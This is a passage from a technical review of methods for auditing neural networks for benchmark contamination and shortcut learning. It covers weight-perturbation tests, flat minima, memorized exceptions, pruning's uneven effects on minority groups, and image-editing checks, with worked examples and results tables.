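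Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that only the first of these methods is usable at benchmark scale, and only with clean data that closely match the suspect data. Residual-Noise Fingerprinting has a similar requirement. Le and colleagues report that it misses more contaminated items when over 10% of the calibration set is contaminated.

An auditor who had 512 clean questions that matched a benchmark could skip the rounding and ask the model to answer them. Braun describes GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems written to match GSM8K in difficulty and style, on which some models scored up to 8 points lower. A gap like this could come from leaked questions, practice on the benchmark's format or a slight difference in difficulty, but it directly measures how much the original score overstates performance on similar problems. Rounding residuals would mainly add information about which questions the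 model had seen, but most of the questions they flagged could be ones it had not seen.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes how benchmark designers can make later audits easier by rewording the questions before release so that their word choices contain a hidden statistical pattern. A model that trains on these questions picks up traces of the pattern, and the auditor can calculate how likely those traces would be by chance. The experiments used 1-billion-weight models trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens. The method cannot be applied to questions that are already public in their original wording.

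## Detecting narrow shortcuts

A perturbation test for contamination assumes that memorized answers are fragile. That assumption is less justified for a network that relies on a shortcut, a simple rule that works on the training data but fails when an incidental correlation breaks. If the shortcut separates the classes by a wide margin, the network may withstand more perturbation than one that learned the intended rule. The test is more promising when a shortcut fits most of the training data and the network memorizes the exceptions.

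### A shortcut with a wide margin

Suppose each example has a label y of 1 or −1 and two features. The shortcut feature is 3y and the true feature is y, so both predict the label perfectly in the training data. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total, f. Its margin is yf, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The margin is 3 if the classifier has a weight of 1 on the shortcut and 0 on the true feature, and 1 if the weights are reversed.

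Now add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both weights. If m is the original margin, the new margin is

$$yf=m+1.5\,\varepsilon_s+0.5\,\varepsilon_t$$

where the two ε terms are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The total noise has a standard deviation of about 1.58 for both classifiers. It outweighs a margin of 3 about 3% of the time and a margin of 1 about 26% of the time. An auditor who treated fragility as a warning would therefore prefer the shortcut classifier, although it is wrong on every input where the shortcut feature has the opposite sign.

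Using both features does not solve the problem. Among classifiers whose weight vector has length 1, the most robust gives the shortcut three times the weight of the true feature. Its error rate under the same noise is about 2%. But the shortcut contributes nine times as much to the weighted sum as the true feature does, so this classifier also gives the wrong answer when the shortcut reverses.

The difference depends on the size of the weights. If the second classifier had a weight of 3 on the true feature, its margin would be 3 and its error rate 3%, the same as the first classifier's. Making the noise proportional to each weight also removes the difference, because the unused weight stays at zero and both original classifiers fail about 2% of the time. Correcting for scale would stop the auditor from preferring the shortcut, but it would not reveal which classifier used it.

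### Flatness and shortcuts in trained networks

Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, found some evidence of this pattern in a trained network. They added a small white patch to one corner of every even digit in the MNIST training set, then trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones. They plotted the loss along the straight line from the network's starting weights to its trained weights. The loss near the trained weights was "surprisingly flat" for the network trained with the patch, but formed a valley for the network trained without it.

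This is weak evidence about weight noise, because the plot shows only one of a great many directions. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that such plots can show broader minima even when sharpness measures that correct for scale have increased. The network with the patch may also have been more confident, which by itself lowers curvature. Adnan and colleagues left measurements of curvature to future work.

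They also estimated how much information a network's internal representation kept about its input, using a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks. The estimate fell sharply once the network began to use the patch. A network that only has to detect a patch can discard nearly everything else in the image. Such a simple rule could also have a short description, and a compression bound would then guarantee a small generalization gap, but only for new images from the same source, where even digits still carry the patch.

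Training can favor a shortcut even when the network can learn the true rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies inputs made of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is a shortcut that usually equals the label.

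Early in training, the weights on the third number receive a gradient roughly √d times as large as the XOR feature does, and they then grow exponentially. Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, those examples produce little further gradient, and the XOR feature almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and to 0% on those that contradict it. This happens even with about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

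Each training step uses new examples, so this network cannot memorize exceptions and fails only because of the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar did not perturb the trained weights, but the large margins suggest that moderate noise would do little harm on examples that follow the shortcut.

The proof applies only when exceptions become extremely rare as d grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR without forgetting the shortcut. Some neurons specialized in XOR and others in the shortcut.

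Theory also links flatness to simplicity. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a class of two-layer networks, training with random label noise leads to the flattest weights that fit the data, and it connects these weights to simpler structure in the network. This bias would favor whichever is simpler, the shortcut or the intended rule.

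#### SAM and harder features

Training for flatness can also help a network learn features that a shortcut would otherwise suppress. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) compared SAM with SGD on images with two features that were correlated in training. They then trained a probe to read each feature from the network's last layer, using data in which the features were unrelated. They called the feature with the lower error under SGD "easy" and the other "hard".

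The table gives the probe's error. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and CIFAR-MNIST combines photographs with handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD → SAM | Hard feature, SGD → SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Hair color, 10.9% → 8.7% | Gender, 20.9% → 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Bird type, 11.7% → 7.8% | Background, 21.8% → 19.7% |
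| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit, 0.1% → 0.1% | Photograph, 12.7% → 10.2% |

This is only limited evidence that seeking flat minima makes shortcuts less of a problem. In the first two datasets, the usual task is to identify hair color or bird type, so researchers usually regard the hard feature as the shortcut. SAM improved the network's representation of both the shortcut and the intended feature. CIFAR-MNIST is the clearest case of SAM improving a feature that an easier one had crowded out. Even there, the probe measures only what information the last layer contains, and the network could still base its own answers on the digit.

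Springer and colleagues attribute the improvement to how SAM balances the learning of easy and hard features, not to flatness. In a small artificial network, the temporary weight change that SAM makes before each update reduced the easy feature's influence relative to the hard one's. Examples that the network already fitted using the easy feature then counted for more, and the network learned the hard feature faster. Reproducing these two effects without SAM gave the same benefit. Measuring only the flatness of the finished network would not reveal this process.

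### Shortcuts with memorized exceptions

In many datasets, a shortcut fits most examples, so a network can use it for those and memorize the exceptions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how the majority examples contribute little to further learning once the shortcut fits them confidently, and the network then overfits the minority.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) show that memorization can allow a shortcut to survive. They trained a linear classifier on data with a true feature that always matched the label and a more prominent shortcut that matched it 90% of the time. In one version, the inputs contained only these two features. The classifier learned the shortcut first, but it could reduce its remaining errors only by using the true feature, and it eventually generalized well. In the other version, each example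 also had its own random features. The classifier used these to memorize the examples where the shortcut failed, so it could reduce its remaining errors without learning the true feature.

Its training accuracy was then perfect, but it failed on new exceptions. Similar failures occur with real images. A network trained in the standard way on CelebA averaged 95.6% test accuracy, but only 47.2% on the group where it did worst.

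The margin example helps explain why a network might prefer this solution. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature was always equal to the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and agreed with the label in about 90% of examples. The other 298 were random. The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the shortcut usually disagreed with the label.

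Standard training on such data converges toward the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The large shortcut feature needs only a small weight, but it gives the wrong answer on the exceptions. To correct those answers, the classifier can add the exceptions' random features, each multiplied by its label, to its weights. This raises the margin of each exception in proportion to the number of random features, but changes the margins of the other examples only by about the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that when exceptions are rare enough, and the number of random features and the shortcut's scale are large enough, the resulting classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the true feature. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) also traces the problem to training's tendency to avoid memorization,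 which can favor a shortcut that leaves only a few exceptions to memorize.

Weight noise should affect the memorized exceptions first in Puli and colleagues' classifier. All the inputs have a length of about 20, so plain noise shifts their outputs by similar amounts. The exceptions have smaller margins, so a smaller shift is enough to change their predicted labels.

An overall accuracy score can hide this difference. Suppose a network has a margin of 3 on 950 ordinary training images and a margin of 1 on 50 memorized exceptions. A second network has learned the true rule and has a margin of 2 on all 1,000 images. Under noise that shifts the outputs with a standard deviation of 1, the expected accuracies are:

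| | Ordinary images | Exceptions | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut with memorized exceptions | 99.9% | 84.1% | 99.1% |
| True rule | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The network that uses the shortcut looks more robust overall, even though its accuracy on the exceptions falls by 16 points. The auditor can see this drop only by knowing which images are exceptions.

### Channels that affect minority images

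You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for the parts of a network that memorize exceptions. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to identify birds in the Waterbirds dataset. Land birds on land and water birds on water form the majority groups, and the other two combinations are the minorities. For each group, they then set the one to three channels (feature maps) with the largest gradients to zero and measured the change in accuracy on the training images.

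| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land birds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Land birds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Water birds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Water birds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Zeroing these few channels changed accuracy by up to 12 points in the minority groups, but by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. Choosing the channels with the largest weights, which does not require group labels, had a similar effect. (These channels have nothing to do with the "shortcut neurons" that Zhu and colleagues identified in contaminated language models.)

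The low training accuracy on the minority groups makes the results harder to interpret. The network misclassified more than half of the land birds on water, so it had not memorized most of that group. Many of the images it classified correctly may have been close to the boundary between the classes, where any damage to the network could change the answer. However, these interventions lowered training accuracy on the minority groups in nearly every setting, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. This difference supports the view that these channels helped the network remember particular training images, since closeness to the boundary would not easily explain it.

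You et al. also trained networks to produce similar features with and without the most important channels. With ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on the worst test group by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. Reducing reliance on a few channels may explain the improvement, but the method also gives more weight to difficult images, which could help the minority groups without removing any memorized information.

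Random noise would be a weaker test than these targeted changes. When the researchers added noise to the selected channels, accuracy changed much less than when they zeroed them, although the minority groups were still more sensitive. *FairDropout* (2025) extends the neuron-level work of Maini and colleagues from wrong labels to shortcuts.

### Unequal losses under pruning

Pruning can also harm small groups more than large ones. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) pruned the smallest weights from a ResNet-18 that classified faces into five ethnic categories. Accuracy on the largest category, with 42% of the images, barely changed, and it rose at high levels of pruning. Accuracy on the smallest category, with 7% of the images, started much lower and fell sharply.

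Tran and colleagues explain this with a bound on the rise in loss for a group a. If pruning changes the weights by Δ, the rise is at most about

$$\|g_a\|\,\|\Delta\|+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}(H_a)\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

where g_a is the gradient of the group's loss and H_a is its Hessian. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of the groups must balance. If one group has 90% of the examples and the other has 10%, the smaller group's gradient is nine times as long. Its loss can therefore be much more sensitive to a small step in the wrong direction. This first term averages to zero under random weight noise but can matter for pruning.

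The second term tends to be larger for groups near the boundary between classes, where the network is less certain. A group can therefore be fragile because it is small or difficult, even if the network has not memorized it. The experiment also did not test for a shortcut, since the groups were the categories the network was trained to identify.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) provides a closer test, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CelebA to decide whether a person was blond. Blond women made up about 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%, so a network could use gender as a shortcut. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall test accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the effect on errors varied between groups.

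| Error on test images | Before pruning | After pruning | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-blond men labeled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | +0.46 points |
| Non-blond women labeled blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | +0.27 points |
| Blond men labeled non-blond | 62.65% | 67.92% | +5.27 points |
| Blond women labeled non-blond | 19.09% | 26.78% | +7.69 points |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize that the first error rate rose by 49.5% relative to its starting value, compared with 6.3% for women. But non-blond men follow the gender shortcut, and blond men are the exceptions. The network lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on blond men than on blond women, but it lost a larger share of the images it had previously classified correctly, about 14% compared with 10%. Whether the exceptions were more fragile therefore depends on the measure.

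The researchers used test images and pruned the networks during training, as Hooker, Courville and colleagues did in their ImageNet pruning study. The pattern may therefore differ for memorized images or for networks damaged after training.

The pruning method can change the result too. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained CelebA networks for longer and chose weights to prune across the whole network instead of layer by layer. They removed 90% to 95% of the weights without a significant increase in bias, although bias grew at higher levels of pruning. Networks trained to predict 40 attributes together were also less prone to bias than those trained on one attribute. Iofinova and colleagues could identify the images most at risk of biased predictions after pruning by using only the unpruned network, so damaging the network may add little to its original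 outputs for that purpose.

### Damaging the weights or altering the data

Perturbation is most useful if the auditor has labels for the groups but no clean test images, and the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. If accuracy on land birds over water falls much sooner than accuracy on land birds over land as the perturbation grows, the network may have memorized the first group. If labeled test images are available, the auditor can compare accuracy on the groups directly. For example, the network trained by You and colleagues scored 97% on land birds over land and 36% on land birds over water before any perturbation.

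If accuracy on known exceptions falls quickly when the weights are perturbed, the auditor still needs a control, which could be a set of equally rare images that the shortcut classifies correctly, such as an unusual land bird on land. If accuracy falls equally fast on both groups, rarity may be the explanation. When there are more than two classes, the auditor can also check which wrong answers the perturbed copies of the network give. If they tend to assign each exception to the class that its background suggests, that points to a background shortcut. This check doesn't work with only two classes, because every mistake on an exception then agrees with the shortcut.

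Without group labels, an auditor could collect the images whose classifications change first and ask people to look for a common feature. Hooker and colleagues propose a similar procedure based on disagreements between pruned and unpruned networks, which they found occurred disproportionately on images with rare attributes. But they point out that the procedure finds nothing in the training data if both sets of networks fit it perfectly.

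None of these methods works when a shortcut holds across all the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that a perfect correlation can still be spurious. If every photograph of a water bird has a photographer's signature and no photograph of a land bird does, the network has no exceptions to memorize and may be very robust to weight perturbation. The auditor has no minority group to compare, and new photographs from the same collection would not reveal the shortcut either.

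Altering the images can reveal a narrow shortcut. The auditor could remove the signature from a photograph of a water bird, or add one to a photograph of a land bird, and see whether the network's answer changes. The auditor can edit training images, so new photographs aren't needed. Adnan and colleagues' network had a much higher loss on test digits without the patch than a network trained without it. Puli and colleagues reversed the usual relationship between the shortcut and the label, which revealed the shortcut in a classifier that had fitted every training example.

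Tests on altered data can reveal a shortcut only if the auditor suspects the right feature. Editing an image can also leave unnatural edges or colors that themselves change the model's answer. To check for this, the auditor could make similar edits that leave the suspected feature unchanged, such as replacing one grassy background with another.
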